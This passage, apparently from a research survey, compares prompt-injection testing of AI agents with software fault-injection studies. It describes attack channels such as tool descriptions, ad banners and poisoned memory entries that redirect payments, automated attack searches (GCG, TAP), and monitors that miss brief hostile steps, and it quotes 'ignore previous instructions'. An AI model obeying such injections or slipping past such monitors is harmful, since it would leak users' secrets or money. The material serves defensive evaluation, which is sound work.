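| OpenAI o1 | 85.7% | 16.7% |

In many cases the agent began the attacker's task but didn't complete it, because it clicked on the wrong element, forgot the instruction or went back to the user's request. Evtimov and colleagues call this "security through incompetence". Claude reached the attacker's goal in about one in 15 of the cases where it was diverted, and o1, which handled web pages better, in about one in five. If an agent like Claude got better at completing tasks, the share of attacks that fully succeed against it could rise from 3.6% towards 53.6%, even if it were diverted no more often.

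A tester who wants to estimate the harm an agent can do today should use complete success, and one who wants to know how a more capable agent might behave should also measure diversion. Diversion is harder to measure because a language model judges it and can make mistakes. Researchers don't always use the same measure. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) counts a diverted agent as a successful attack on WASP, so its figures aren't comparable with complete-success rates from the same cases.

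WASP's main results also assume that the attacker knows what the user asked for. When Evtimov and colleagues withheld this from the attacker, the diversion rate for Claude with a warning in its instructions fell from 50% to 32%. Other features make the attacks easier to avoid. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) points out that one user task asks the agent to post a specified comment on an issue, which it can do without reading the description that contains the attack. The paper replaces this task with one where the correct comment depends on the description, so the agent has to read it. The default issue title, "A note from a gentleman thief", is also fairly conspicuous.

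Newer models resist some of these attacks well but remain vulnerable to others. *Prismata* (2026) reports that WASP's plain attack succeeded only once in one of its settings, even without the defence under test. *ANGLER* (2026) still finds a wide gap between the two ways of scoring, as agents engaged with hostile pop-ups in 52.4% of cases but attackers achieved their goal in 17.1%. Those averages include old models. GPT-4o engaged with 83.3% of the pop-ups, while GPT-6.1 Sol engaged with no more than 5.4% of any of the four types of attack that work through the web page's environment. But direct prompt injection succeeded against GPT-6.1 Sol in 32.5% of cases, so even a current model's low score on one type of attack evidently doesn't carry over to another.

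AgentDojo's strict scoring can also hide an agent's failed attempts to obey injected instructions. *Render Before Reading* (2026) reports that no attack succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 with its default instructions, but the agent had often put off a vague financial request instead of rejecting it. The researchers then told it to act without asking for clarification. This change makes the test a better measure of whether the model obeys injections, but a worse measure of the risk in a product whose agent does ask for clarification.

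A more detailed record of each run would show these differences. *AgentDrift* (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, 2026) labels every step in 12,536 synthetic runs, marking where the injection enters and which later actions serve the attacker. A simple detector found 88.0% of the attacks in which the agent worked for the attacker until the end, but only 8.2% of those in which it took one or two hostile steps and then returned to the user's task. A single hostile step may be enough to leak a password, so a monitor tuned on complete takeovers could miss serious attacks. The runs all come from one model, which repeated some templates heavily, so the percentages may not hold for real agents.

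### Harder tasks, similar attacks

Several newer sets are meant to correct these faults. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) focuses on the user's tasks and reports that only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan after reading something. A defence can therefore set the plan at the start and ignore every outside instruction with almost no loss in task performance. Real work often depends on such instructions, for example when a notice on a checkout page says that the user must log in first.

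AgentDyn has 60 user tasks in shopping, software projects and daily life. Each requires replanning and contains at least one helpful instruction from a third party. The average task takes 7.1 steps, compared with 3.5 in AgentDojo. Pairing the tasks with 28 attacker goals gives 560 cases. With GPT-4o as the agent, the results were:

| Defence | User tasks completed, no attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
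| None | 53.3% | 37.8% |
| Spotlighting (marks outside text as data) | 55.0% | 27.6% |
| ProtectAI (detects injections) | 0% | 0.9% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% |
| DRIFT (plans first, then checks changes) | 30.0% | 0.8% |

Meta SecAlign was the best compromise. It completed 55% of tasks and followed 9.0% of attacks, compared with 1.9% of attacks on AgentDojo. CaMeL's failure to complete any tasks may be partly due to the setup, since *AutoDojo* (2026) left CaMeL out of its own tests on these tasks because CaMeL needs extensive policies written for each suite. *AutoDojo* also classes 18 of the 60 tasks as fully specified by the user, so some tasks are less open-ended than others.

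AgentDyn improves the user tasks more than the attacks. Its default attack is still one generic template, and it pairs attacker goals with user tasks as AgentDojo does. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the attacks are weak against the latest models and say they mainly wanted to measure how much useful work a defence prevents.

AgentDyn puts its attacks in more plausible places than AgentDojo does. In one AgentDojo case, the injection is in the main text of a website whose owner is harmless. AgentDyn puts it in an advertising banner, which an outsider could buy. This is a sensible choice for an attack on a visitor, although site operators wrote most of the injections in the web scan. AgentDyn also leaves personal details out of its attacks, on the grounds that real attackers usually target many users at once. That fits mass-mailed injections, but the set would contain nothing like the GitHub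 attacks that named a project's own tools.

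## Faults and attacks that survive ordinary defences

An attack can follow a method that real attackers use and arrive through a channel that outsiders can write to, yet be so easy to recognise that every current agent ignores it. Researchers who inject faults into software ran into the same problem. The fault types in the injection tool G-SWFIT come from bugs that reached users, but the tool can remove a function call whose absence crashes the program the first time anyone runs it. A programmer would find that mistake within minutes, before it reached any user.

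Engineers call a fault residual if it gets past the testing done before release. They inject faults largely to evaluate safeguards, such as a backup component that takes over after a crash. In service, a safeguard only has to deal with residual faults, so Natella argues that a faultload, the set of faults to inject, should consist of faults that would have survived testing. Injecting only obvious bugs could make a backup look more reliable than it is, since it may handle subtle bugs badly.

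Copying faults from records of fixed bugs doesn't guarantee that the faults would survive ordinary defences, because developers find most bugs before release. In *What Makes Software Bugs Escape Testing?*, Cotroneo, De Rosa and colleagues (2026) searched C, C++ and Java projects on GitHub and identified 186,392 bugs that developers had caught before release and 7,128 that had escaped. The ratio is rough because they discarded ambiguous cases, but it explains why they warn about survivorship bias, where people who rely on collections of fixed bugs design testing tools around the faults that tests already catch.

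### 76,416 faults and the developers' own tests

Natella examined how many of G-SWFIT's faults would have escaped testing, in a study also published in a journal as *On Fault Representativeness of Software Fault Injection* (2013). The targets were the widely used database engines MySQL and PostgreSQL, and the kernel of RTEMS, a small operating system for devices that must respond on time. All three come with the tests that their developers use.

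The researchers drew 50 of these tests at random for each system. They then applied G-SWFIT's fault types to the source files that the tests reach and built a separate copy of the program for each fault. They ran all 50 tests on every copy, for a total of 3,820,800 runs. A test caught the fault if the program crashed, gave a wrong answer or took too long. If more than half of the tests caught a fault, the researchers judged it unrealistic, reasoning that developers would have found and fixed it.

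| System | Faults injected | Code that the 50 tests ran | Faults judged unrealistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| MySQL | 39,539 | 51% | 14.57% |
| PostgreSQL | 32,915 | 58% | 23.13% |
| RTEMS | 3,962 | 72% | 72.23% |

*Representativeness Analysis of Injected Software Faults in Complex Software* (Natella, Cotroneo and colleagues, 2010), an earlier study of one database, gave a similar figure of 15%.

Natella set the cut-off at 50% for simplicity. Any cut-off between 20% and 90% would give similar results, because most faults made either fewer than 20% or more than 90% of the tests fail.

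The researchers also checked whether a different workload would expose the faults that the tests had missed. They took a random third of the MySQL faults that at most three tests had caught, about 9,200, and ran each for 30 minutes under TPC-C, a standard benchmark that imitates heavy business use of a database. Only 2.4% caused a failure. The rate was 1.0% for faults that no test had caught and 4.6% for those caught by three, so the number of tests that catch a fault seems to reflect how hard it is to find.

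This check has no control group, because the researchers did not run TPC-C on faults that most tests had caught. If TPC-C uses only a small part of MySQL, it would expose few faults of any kind, and 2.4% would be unremarkable.

### Whether escaping the tests makes a fault realistic

The researchers did not compare their surviving faults with bugs that users later found in MySQL, PostgreSQL or RTEMS. Instead, they relied on whether a fault escaped the developers' tests, a proxy that has several weaknesses.

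The cut-off is lenient. Developers normally investigate even a single failing test, so a truly residual fault would have to pass every test. The sizes of the TPC-C samples imply that about 11,900 of the MySQL faults, or 30%, passed every test. By this stricter rule, 70% of the MySQL faults would be unrealistic instead of 15%, and the share would probably be higher if the researchers had run all 469 available tests. The choice of cut-off therefore matters a great deal near zero, though it hardly matters between 20% and 90%. One argument for leniency is that developers add tests after they find bugs, so today's tests may be better than the tests that missed past bugs.

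The stricter rule has a different problem. A fault that can never cause a failure also passes every test. Suppose the tool deletes a line that sets a counter to zero when the counter is always zero already. The program behaves as before, so the fault looks residual. Some of the 11,900 may be of this sort, and the test results can't show how many.

The results also depend on how thoroughly the developers test. The full RTEMS test suite runs 96% of the kernel's code, compared with 76% for MySQL and 66% for PostgreSQL, so the same mistake could count as unrealistic in RTEMS and realistic in MySQL. This is reasonable because better testing leaves fewer residual faults, but it means the 72% for RTEMS reflects the quality of its tests as well as G-SWFIT's choice of faults.

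Whether a fault survives testing depends on the tests as well as on the fault. In *An Exploratory Study of Field Failures*, Gazzola, Mariani and colleagues (2017) examined 119 bug reports from users of three Eclipse programming add-ons, the office suite OpenOffice and the web platform Nuxeo. They judged that 70% of the faults were inherently hard to detect before release, because developers could not reproduce the conditions, did not know about them, or would have had too many combinations to try. They attributed the other 30% to weak testing. In *Testing Software in Production Environments with Data from the Field*, Gazzola, Mariani and colleagues (2022) tested two Java libraries with tests that run in the production environment, on whatever data is there. These tests exposed 33% of the faults that the original tests had missed.

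Similarly, a residual attack is one that gets past the defences already in place, which for an agent may include the model's training, a filter and a request for the user's approval. Stock phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" are now like faults that almost any test catches. Few of the injections from the web scan worked in Khodayari and colleagues' trials, and none of the original AgentDojo attacks that Chang and colleagues tried worked on GPT-5.6 Luna.

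A tester could screen attacks as Natella screened faults, by running each one against several current models and common defences and recording how many stop it. The tester would again have to choose a cut-off. A stronger panel of models would make more attacks look unrealistic, so the tester should report which models and defences were used and when. An attack that asks for nothing harmful might pass every filter, like the deleted line that made no difference. To exclude such attacks, the tester can check that each attack works on at least one undefended agent. This should not be the agent under test, because picking attacks known to beat it would inflate its attack success rate.

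### The same fault in a different place

The researchers also found that a fault's location clearly affected whether it escaped the tests, but they detected no effect of fault type. If a programmer forgets a function call in a routine that every database query passes through, nearly every test will fail, but the same omission in a rarely used option may go unnoticed for years. In about half of the RTEMS files, more than half of the tests caught every fault.

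The evidence that location matters is much stronger than the evidence that fault type doesn't. The researchers compared the easily caught faults with the rest using a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which assesses whether two sets of values could come from the same distribution. The p-values were all about 0.0005 or lower for files and functions, but 0.43, 0.49 and 0.995 for fault types. The fault-type p-values match what the test gives with only 12 or 13 values on each side, which suggests that the researchers compared one figure per fault type instead of thousands of individual faults. A comparison that small would detect only a large difference.

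Few testers can do millions of runs before every campaign, so Natella proposed a way to choose locations in advance. The method measures each function's size, the number of paths through it, and how many other functions it is connected to by direct or indirect calls. A decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about these measurements, then learns from examples which functions are good places to inject faults. For MySQL, the first question is whether more than 62 functions call the function. If 62 or fewer do, it is usually a good place, probably because fewer tests depend on it.

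The researchers trained the tree on a third of the functions and tested it on the rest. They estimated that using its choices would raise the share of hard-to-catch faults by 6.6 percentage points in MySQL, 4.1 in PostgreSQL and 26.1 in RTEMS, while cutting the number of faults to inject by 30%, 45% and 61%. Even then, nearly half of the RTEMS faults would be easy to catch.

A tester with a new system has no examples to train on, so the researchers also tried clustering, which sorts functions into two groups by their measurements, and injected faults only into the less connected group. This did nearly as well for the databases, and its gain for RTEMS was 16.2 points. But they chose the rule for picking the group by comparing several rules on the same three systems. Another rule worked for the databases but usually picked the wrong functions in RTEMS, so the method may do worse on a fourth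 system.

Field data suggest that these measurements leave out an important factor, the history of the code. Cotroneo and colleagues found that escaped bugs were concentrated in older code that developers had changed often. The code's history distinguished these bugs from pre-release bugs better than its structure did, particularly in Java, and Natella's method uses only structure. However, Cotroneo and colleagues inferred from the text of each report whether a bug had escaped. For example, they took a section on how to reproduce the problem as a sign that the report came from a user, although developers can write such sections too.

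### The same attack through a different entry point

For an agent, the closest counterpart to a fault's location is an attack's entry point. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, the study of 13 models on AgentDojo, changed only the entry point, keeping the attack text, user tasks, attacker's goals and scoring the same. It gave each agent a tool controlled by an attacker and put the attack text either in the tool's output, where AgentDojo's attacks normally arrive, or in the tool's description, which the model reads before it decides which tools to use.

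| Model | Attack success through tool output | Attack success through tool description |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 8.8% | 74.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 29.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.9% | 6.8% |
| Average of all 13 models | 37.5% | 31.5% |

No attack delivered through tool outputs succeeded against GPT-5.4 in any of the four suites, but attacks delivered through tool descriptions had success rates ranging from 18.1% in banking to 40.5% in travel. A tester who used only tool outputs would have wrongly concluded that the model was immune.

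The 13 models form 78 pairs, and in 35 of these (44.9%) the model that was safer against attacks through tool outputs was less safe against attacks through tool descriptions. Two unrelated rankings would disagree on about half of the pairs, so for these models, knowing which of two was safer against one kind of attack barely helped predict which was safer against the other. Some of the reversals are between models with similar rates, so their order matters little.

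Testing only through tool outputs distorted rankings more than estimates of each model's worst case. For the median model, the rate through tool outputs was 1.4 percentage points below the higher of its two rates. The average gap was 9.1 points, or 2.1 without Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5.4. A tester can't tell in advance whether a new model will be one of these exceptions. A model's results on three suites correctly predicted its weaker entry point on the fourth 76.9% of the time, but results for other companies' models predicted it much less accurately.

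The entry point also affected which defences appeared to work. On three models in the banking suite, repeating the user's request after each tool result cut the success rate of attacks through tool outputs from 18.1% to 10.4%. With the same defence, attacks through tool descriptions succeeded 54.6% of the time, slightly more often than the 51.1% with no defence. A filter that withholds tools from the agent stopped every attack through both entry points, but it also reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed from 64.6% to 27.1%.

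Natella's conclusion that location matters and type does not would be a poor guide here. The study found that models differed even more in which attacker goals worked against them than in which entry point was weaker, so a tester has to vary both. It covered only two entry points and mainly one style of attack text, so it can't show how rankings would change for email, shared documents or stored memory.

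Testers also have to consider who can use each entry point. To write a tool's description, an attacker generally has to supply the tool or break into the supplier's systems. If a company's agent uses only tools the company wrote, attacks through tool descriptions should get little weight in its attack set, and testing only attacks through tool outputs may be adequate. That testing could miss the greatest danger if the agent connects to tools from strangers.

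### Faults and attacks that wait

Some faults escape tests because they take effect only under rare conditions. For example, a programmer may forget the lock that makes two parts of a program take turns updating a record. The program then fails only if one part writes to the record during the fraction of a second when the other is using it, so tests may run the faulty code thousands of times without a failure.

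If a program crashes because of unlucky timing, a backup component that repeats the request will probably succeed, since the same timing is unlikely to recur. But if an ordinary coding mistake caused the crash, the backup runs the same code and crashes too. Testing a good backup with ordinary coding mistakes can therefore make it look useless.

Natella and Cotroneo found this effect in air traffic control software in *Emulation of Transient Software Faults for Dependability Assessment* (2010). The component they tested manages flight plans and has a backup copy. They defined 20 states for it, based on how many requests were waiting or in progress. They injected 533 faults with G-SWFIT and ran each under three workloads, all of which took the component through every state.

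Natella's account of the experiment shows that most of the faults did not behave like timing faults. About 56% took effect while the component was starting up or handling its first request. When the backup took over, it also failed in 93% of cases. No injected fault took effect in seven of the 20 states, so the test did not show how well the system recovers from a failure in those states.

The researchers then created timing faults and controlled when each took effect. They first recorded which parts of the program use locks to protect shared data. For each experiment, they chose two parts that use the same data and disabled the lock protecting it. When the system reached the state they wanted to test, they paused one part just before it read the data, let the other overwrite the data, then let the first continue. This produced failures in six of the seven untested states, leaving one (5%)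 untested.

The figures depend on the researchers' simplified model, since a full model would have had thousands of states. Forcing a fault to take effect also shows only what happens when the rare condition occurs, not how often it would occur, which a tester needs to know to make a forecast.

Conditional attacks and attacks on an agent's memory can also remain dormant. Suppose an attacker's email causes an agent to record in its memory that a supplier has changed its bank account. The agent then finishes its current task correctly. If the test ends there and checks only whether money has moved, the tester will record a failed attack, even though the agent may send money to the attacker the next time it is asked to pay that supplier.

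The risk depends on three probabilities. Let s be the chance that the agent stores the attacker's entry, t the chance that a later session includes the request that triggers it, and o the chance that the agent then obeys. If the entry stays in memory and sessions are independent, then

chance of success within n later sessions = s · (1 − (1 − t · o)ⁿ)

With invented values of s = 40%, t = 2% and o = 50%, the chance of success is 0.4% in the next session and 25% within 100 sessions. A test with a single later session would greatly underestimate the risk of leaving the entry in place.

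Testers can use Natella and Cotroneo's solution by putting the entry into memory themselves and then making the triggering request. This measures o in a few dozen runs instead of thousands. They can measure s separately and estimate t from records of what users normally ask for. They should also try the request in different states, such as after the user has approved a similar payment or when memory contains a conflicting entry.

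An attacker chooses what triggers an attack, whereas a timing fault occurs when two parts of a program happen to collide. The attacker can pick a request that is routine for the victim but that a tester is unlikely to include, so a trigger's rarity in tests is weak evidence that it is rare in use.

### Easy attacks that people really send

One objection to screening out easy attacks is that real attackers routinely send them. Most of the injections in the web scan were crude, so a set of only attacks that survive current defences would look very different from what the scan found.

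The objection rests on a real difference between faults and attacks. Testing removes easy faults before a program reaches users, because developers fix the faults they find. A defence such as a filter stops easy attacks from succeeding, but attackers can still send them again, to the same agent or to one with no filter.

Whether an attack set needs easy attacks therefore depends on whether it should represent attempts or successes. Take the email company from earlier, with 950 crude and 50 tailored attacks a month, which succeed 2% and 60% of the time. Suppose it installs a filter that blocks 98% of the crude attacks and 20% of the tailored ones, and that the attacks it lets through are as effective as before:

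| Stage | Crude | Tailored | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks attempted | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Attacks that pass the filter | 19 | 40 | 59 |
| Attacks that succeed | 0.4 | 24 | 24.4 |

Attacks succeed in 2.4% of all attempts and in 41% of the attempts that pass the filter. The company needs the 2.4%, which includes the crude attacks, to forecast how many of next month's attacks will succeed. The 41% is more useful for deciding whether to add a second safeguard behind the filter, such as asking the user to confirm payments, because that safeguard will only deal with attacks that have passed the filter. Fault researchers prefer residual faults for the same reason: a backup component only deals with faults that earlier defences have missed.

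The table also shows that crude attacks account for less than 2% of the successes with the filter, but 39% without it. The share without the filter is high because crude attacks can still do a lot of damage if people send enough of them. A tester should have good evidence that these attacks fail before leaving them out.

A hundred runs may be too few to provide that evidence. If the tester tries 100 crude attacks on the unfiltered agent and none succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as 3%, at 95% confidence. With 950 such attacks a month, up to 28 could succeed, almost as many as the 30 from tailored attacks.

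## Whether emulated faults and attacks can stand in for real ones

Most of the faults and attacks in these tests are imitations. An engineer deletes a function call to imitate a programmer's mistake, and a tester writes a hostile email to imitate a criminal's. The argument for using imitations has three premises: real faults and attacks are too scarce to test with, a defect planted in a working system is the nearest thing to a natural one, and systems respond to both in the same way. A forecast depends most on the third premise, which is hard to check because testing it requires real cases.

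### The shortage of real cases

In *Is Mutation an Appropriate Tool for Testing Experiments?*, Andrews, Briand and Labiche (2005) point out that programs of a suitable size with real faults are hard to find and hard to prepare. Researchers need a correct and a faulty version of each program, and there are often too few faults for a statistically significant result. In *Analyzing the Effects of Bugs on Software Interfaces*, Natella, Winter and colleagues injected 10,287 artificial faults because the shared collections they knew of mostly contained a few faults in small programs.

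Real attacks on agents are even scarcer. Nakibly and Babo found only 43 on GitHub, and one small model carried out eight of them (19%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 10% to 33%). An artificial attack set that succeeded 30% of the time on the same model would be hard to distinguish from the real attacks, even though its true success rate might be much higher than theirs. The shortage of real attacks is a good reason to use artificial ones, but it also makes bad imitations hard to detect.

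### Wrong values in place of wrong code

An engineer can imitate a bug by changing the program's code or by corrupting the data it works on. Natella describes a change to the code as "the closest thing to having the fault there in the first place". Corrupting data is quicker. The first tools for it came from research on failing hardware, where electrical interference may flip a single bit. The tools' developers assumed that software faults would corrupt data in similar ways.

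Natella describes an experiment that tested this assumption on programs from a programming contest. The judges had accepted the programs as correct, but the researchers tested them thoroughly and found real faults. They then tried to reproduce the faults with Xception, a tool that uses a processor's debugging features to interrupt a program and alter its instructions or data. This worked for simple mistakes, such as a loop that starts counting at 1 instead of 0. But in another program, the programmer had forgotten to call a function that returns the larger of two numbers. The missing call changed the machine code for several statements, and Xception could not imitate that.

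The tool could not emulate about 44% of software faults, mainly algorithm and function faults. These two classes made up 46% of the C faults that Duraes and Madeira collected, so the gap is not limited to contest programs.

Even when a corrupted value can't reproduce a particular bug, it might still cause the same failures overall. Christmansson, Hiller and Rimén (1998), in *An Experimental Comparison of Fault and Error Injection*, tested this on a program that stops landing aircraft by braking a cable stretched across the runway. They planted 200 faults in the code by hand. Separately, they prepared 675 errors, which flipped bits in memory or in the processor's registers, or delayed the processor by up to four milliseconds. They ran each fault and each error with eight combinations of aircraft weight and speed, using a simulated aircraft:

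| Outcome | Faults in the code (1,600 runs) | All errors (5,400 runs) | Errors in memory only (2,200 runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No failure | 52% | 35% | 55% |
| Aircraft travelled too far | 17% | 30% | 6% |
| Hook slid along the cable | 8% | 9% | 14% |
| Other failures | 23% | 26% | 25% |

Christmansson and colleagues suggest that errors in memory might be an easy substitute for faults, because the failures look quite similar at first glance. A tester could use memory errors to estimate how often something goes wrong, since about the same share of runs finish without a failure. A tester could not use them to estimate which failures occur, because the rates of the two most serious ones, a sliding hook and an aircraft that travels too far, differ widely. Memory errors cause nearly twice as many sliding hooks as faults do, and little more than a third as many overruns.

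Errors are attractive because they are quick to create. Each fault took nearly two minutes, mostly by hand, whereas the parameters for all 675 errors took two and a half minutes in total. But the choice of errors strongly affected the results. On a scale from 0 (no relationship) to 1 (a perfect one), the association between the type of error and the kind of failure was 0.85, compared with 0.28 for the type of fault. The difference is partly due to the design, because the faults were of only three simple types and the errors varied much more. Even so, someone who tests with errors has to justify the mix carefully, because a different mix could give very different results.

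Later researchers corrupted the values that pass between components, which is useful when they can't change a component's code. Jarboui, Arlat and colleagues (2002), in *Analysis of the Effects of Real and Injected Software Faults*, compared errors at Linux's external interface, errors at the interfaces between its internal functions, and real faults in its code. According to Natella, the three had different effects. Moraes, Barbosa and colleagues (2006), in *Injection Of Faults At Component Interfaces And Inside The Component Code*, tested Java and C applications and also found that corrupted parameters had different effects from typical programming mistakes. They add that the difference may not matter to someone who only wants to find weaknesses.

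Lanzaro, Natella and colleagues (2014), in *An Empirical Study of Injected versus Actual Interface Errors*, examined why the effects differ. They planted faults in three widely used software libraries and compared what each library wrote to memory with and without the fault. The faults corrupted much more data than the few bits or bytes that existing tools changed.

Natella and colleagues then extended the work to ten C and C++ programs. Of their 10,287 faults, 31.8% corrupted data that other parts of the program could access, though the share was 12.8% in one program and 71.5% in another. In extreme cases, a single fault corrupted megabytes of data. Most of the wrong values followed a pattern, and the largest group were close to the correct value. Flipped bits, the traditional choice for emulating corrupted data, were uncommon.

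The two studies lead to different advice about error codes, the values a component returns to report a problem. In the three libraries, data was nearly always corrupted when the component returned an error code, so Lanzaro and colleagues recommend injecting both together. In the ten programs, only about 30% of error signals came with corrupted data. Some of this gap arises because Natella and colleagues used a broader definition of a signal, which included the operating system stopping the program for an invalid memory access. They also found that 45.8% of the cases with a signal or corrupted data had corrupted data but no signal. A tester who imitates a faulty component only by returning error codes would miss all of these cases.

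A weakness of most of these comparisons is that the "real" faults were also artificial. Jarboui and colleagues used real ones, but the others planted faults in the code and treated them as the standard. Natella and colleagues acknowledge that if their planted faults don't represent actual bugs, the corrupted data won't either. Lanzaro and colleagues defend the practice partly by citing an experiment on a small safety-critical program, in which 12 known faults and 24 artificial ones produced overlapping errors. That is some support, but 12 faults in one program can't show that the same holds for software in general.

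Agent testers can use a similar shortcut. Suppose a company wants to know whether its users notice fraudulent payments when an agent asks them to confirm one. The tester can insert a fraudulent payment directly, rather than persuading the model to attempt it, and see whether the user approves. Every run then tests the safeguard, even if the model would have resisted most attacks. But the result depends on which payments the tester inserts. A transfer of $10,000 to a stranger is easy to notice, while a real attacker might keep the supplier's name and the correct amount and change only the account number. Bugs sometimes produce plausible wrong values too, but an attacker has a reason to do so every time.

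### Mutants as substitutes for bugs

A mutant is a copy of a program with one small, automatically generated change, such as a plus sign in place of a minus sign. Researchers use mutants to judge test suites, assuming that a suite that detects more mutants will also detect more real faults. Mutants don't look much like real faults, which often involve several lines of code, so this assumption depends on whether tests detect both about equally well.

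Andrews and colleagues were, as far as they knew, the first to check this directly against real faults. Their main subject was Space, a 5,905-line program from the European Space Agency with 38 known faults corrected during testing and use. They generated mutants by changing a constant, swapping an operator, reversing a condition or deleting a statement. This produced 11,379 mutants that compiled, and they ran every tenth one. They drew 5,000 random suites of 100 tests from a pool of 13,585, and compared the share of mutants each suite detected with the share of real faults it detected.

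They concluded that the mutants were similar to the real faults. They also studied seven smaller programs (137 to 513 lines) in which people had planted faults by hand and tried to make them as realistic as possible. These faults appeared to be harder to detect than real ones.

This evidence is indirect because no program had both real and hand-planted faults, so the two kinds could only be compared through mutants. All the real faults came from Space, and the programs differ in size and complexity. But the result still matters for anyone who writes attacks by hand, because what looks realistic to people may be a poor guide to how difficult real cases are. A security expert who tries to write a typical injection may produce something much better than the crude texts that most website authors use.

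Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014), in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, used far more real faults, 357 from five open-source Java programs. They studied both developer-written and automatically generated test suites. A suite that runs more of a program's code tends to detect more mutants and more real faults, so they controlled for how much code each suite ran. They still found a statistically significant correlation between detecting mutants and detecting real faults.

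A correlation supports a weaker claim than equal detection rates do. Suppose three test suites give these results (the numbers are invented):

| Suite | Mutants detected | Real faults detected |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 20% |
| B | 70% | 25% |
| C | 80% | 30% |

The correlation is perfect, and the mutants rank the suites correctly. But anyone who used suite C's score as a forecast would expect 20% of real faults to escape, when in fact 70% do. In this example,

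real faults detected = 0.5 × mutants detected − 10 percentage points

The correlation would be just as strong with any other positive multiplier and any other constant. A tester needs both numbers to convert a mutant score into a forecast, and can estimate them only from real faults.

The size of the test suites can also create a correlation between mutant detection and real-fault detection. Suppose that suites of ten tests detect about 30% of mutants and 15% of real faults, and suites of 100 tests detect about 80% and 50%. Pooling all the suites would show a strong correlation, even if mutant scores were useless for choosing between two suites of the same size. Researchers who later controlled for size, using real faults in large C and Java programs, found only weak correlations. However, the suites with the highest mutant scores still detected significantly more real faults than random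 suites of the same size. Andrews and colleagues avoided the size problem by giving every suite 100 tests, but they compared average detection rates, so they did not show that the suites that detected more mutants also detected more real faults.

Even rankings can differ between artificial and real faults. Developers with thousands of tests want to run the most useful ones first. When researchers compared eight methods for choosing the order, using over 35,000 mutants and 357 real faults, the method that did best on mutants was not always the best on real faults. Agent testers have less evidence to go on. Someone who finds that one defence stops more artificial attacks than another has a reason to prefer it, but would need real attacks to confirm the ranking and even more of them to estimate the success rate.

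### Planted bugs and whole-system failures

Security researchers have a similar problem when they compare fuzzers, programs that look for crashes by feeding a target huge numbers of altered inputs. A tool called LAVA inserts memory errors at known places in real programs, so researchers can count how many a fuzzer finds. Each error takes effect only when the input contains a particular value.

In a later evaluation, researchers ran eight fuzzers on 20 programs with bugs planted by LAVA or similar means. The fuzzers found many of the planted bugs but none of the 50 known natural ones. A likely reason is that the two kinds of bug were in different places relative to the code the fuzzers usually reached. The planted bugs were clearly too easy for results on them to predict how many natural bugs a fuzzer would find. Those results might still have ranked the fuzzers correctly, but the experiment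 couldn't show this because all eight tied at zero on the natural bugs.

Kikuchi, Yoshimura and colleagues (2014), in *Do Injected Faults Cause Real Failures?*, compared whole-system failures caused by injected faults with real ones. They collected 43,742 crash logs from Linux machines in use, then injected 50,000 faults into the Linux file system and ran a workload 71,470 times. They compared the two sets of logs by the cause of the crash, the request the system was handling, and the part of the system that crashed.

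The study's preliminary conclusion is that the injected failures did not represent the real ones, and it suggests that either the faults or the workload was unrealistic. The location of the faults may also have contributed, because the study injected them only into the file system, while real crashes can start anywhere in Linux. Comparing the injected failures only with real file-system crashes would be fairer to the method. But the study shows that building a fault injector on field data doesn't guarantee realistic failures, since faults in the wrong place or an unusual workload can undo the benefit of choosing the right fault types.

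The aircraft experiment also suggests that the workload matters. Christmansson and colleagues found that the kind of failure was more strongly associated with the aircraft's weight and speed (0.42) than with the type of planted fault (0.28). An agent tester who spends months making attack texts realistic, but runs them all while the agent summarises short, tidy documents, may be neglecting the workload.

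### Attacks from templates, machines and people

Testers can use a fixed template for every attack, search automatically for text that works, or ask people to write the attacks. Hofer and colleagues compared two automatic search methods on 80 pairs of AgentDojo tasks, combining five user tasks with four attacker goals from each suite.

One method, GCG, requires access to the model's internals. It places 30 tokens (short pieces of text) around the attacker's instruction and repeatedly replaces them, using the model's gradients to find replacements that make the reply the attacker wants more likely. After 800 steps, the result is usually a plain instruction surrounded by gibberish. The other method, TAP, needs only the agent's replies. A language model writes several attacks, another scores how far the agent complied with each, and the first revises the most promising ones. The resulting texts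 are readable, and many include a claim to some kind of authority.

The researchers ran each search four times for every target and tried each resulting attack six times. Some attacks targeted one known task. Others, called universal attacks, had to work on many tasks without knowing which one the user would request. The table shows the attack success rates on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and GPT-5, a leading model in 2025 that OpenAI has since replaced:

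| Method | Qwen3-4B | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| GCG, one task | 23.0% | Under 1% |
| GCG, universal | 24.1% | Under 1% |
| TAP, one task | 44.6% | 4.5% |
| TAP, universal | 45.2% | 4.7% |

The GCG results for GPT-5 come from attacks made for open models, because the researchers had no access to GPT-5's internals. The results therefore measure how well those attacks transfer to GPT-5, and don't show how well it would resist a GCG attack made for it.

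On Qwen3-4B, a plain instruction with no search succeeded in about 25% of cases in the Slack suite and 20% in banking, and almost never in the workspace and travel suites. With TAP, Slack was again the most vulnerable suite, followed by banking, but the rate for Slack was about 67%. Testing only plain instructions would have correctly identified the two riskiest suites, but would have underestimated a determined attacker's success rate in Slack by more than half. It would also have given little reason to worry about the other two suites.

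The choice of measure can change how two methods compare. Against GPT-5, universal TAP attacks succeeded about as often as single-task attacks. But over the four searches, the universal attacks worked at least once on 30% of the task pairs, while the single-task attacks worked on about 14%, though more reliably. A tester who wants to imitate real attackers therefore has to decide how many attempts those attackers would make, as well as what they would write.

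The success rate of attacks from the same search method can also depend a lot on the model that writes them. Hofer and colleagues used GPT-5 to write the attacks above, then repeated the experiment with the less capable GPT-5-mini. The success rate of universal attacks fell from 45.2% to 10.7% against Qwen3-4B and from 4.7% to 0.4% against GPT-5. The success rate of single-task attacks fell much less, from 44.6% to 36.6% against Qwen3-4B.

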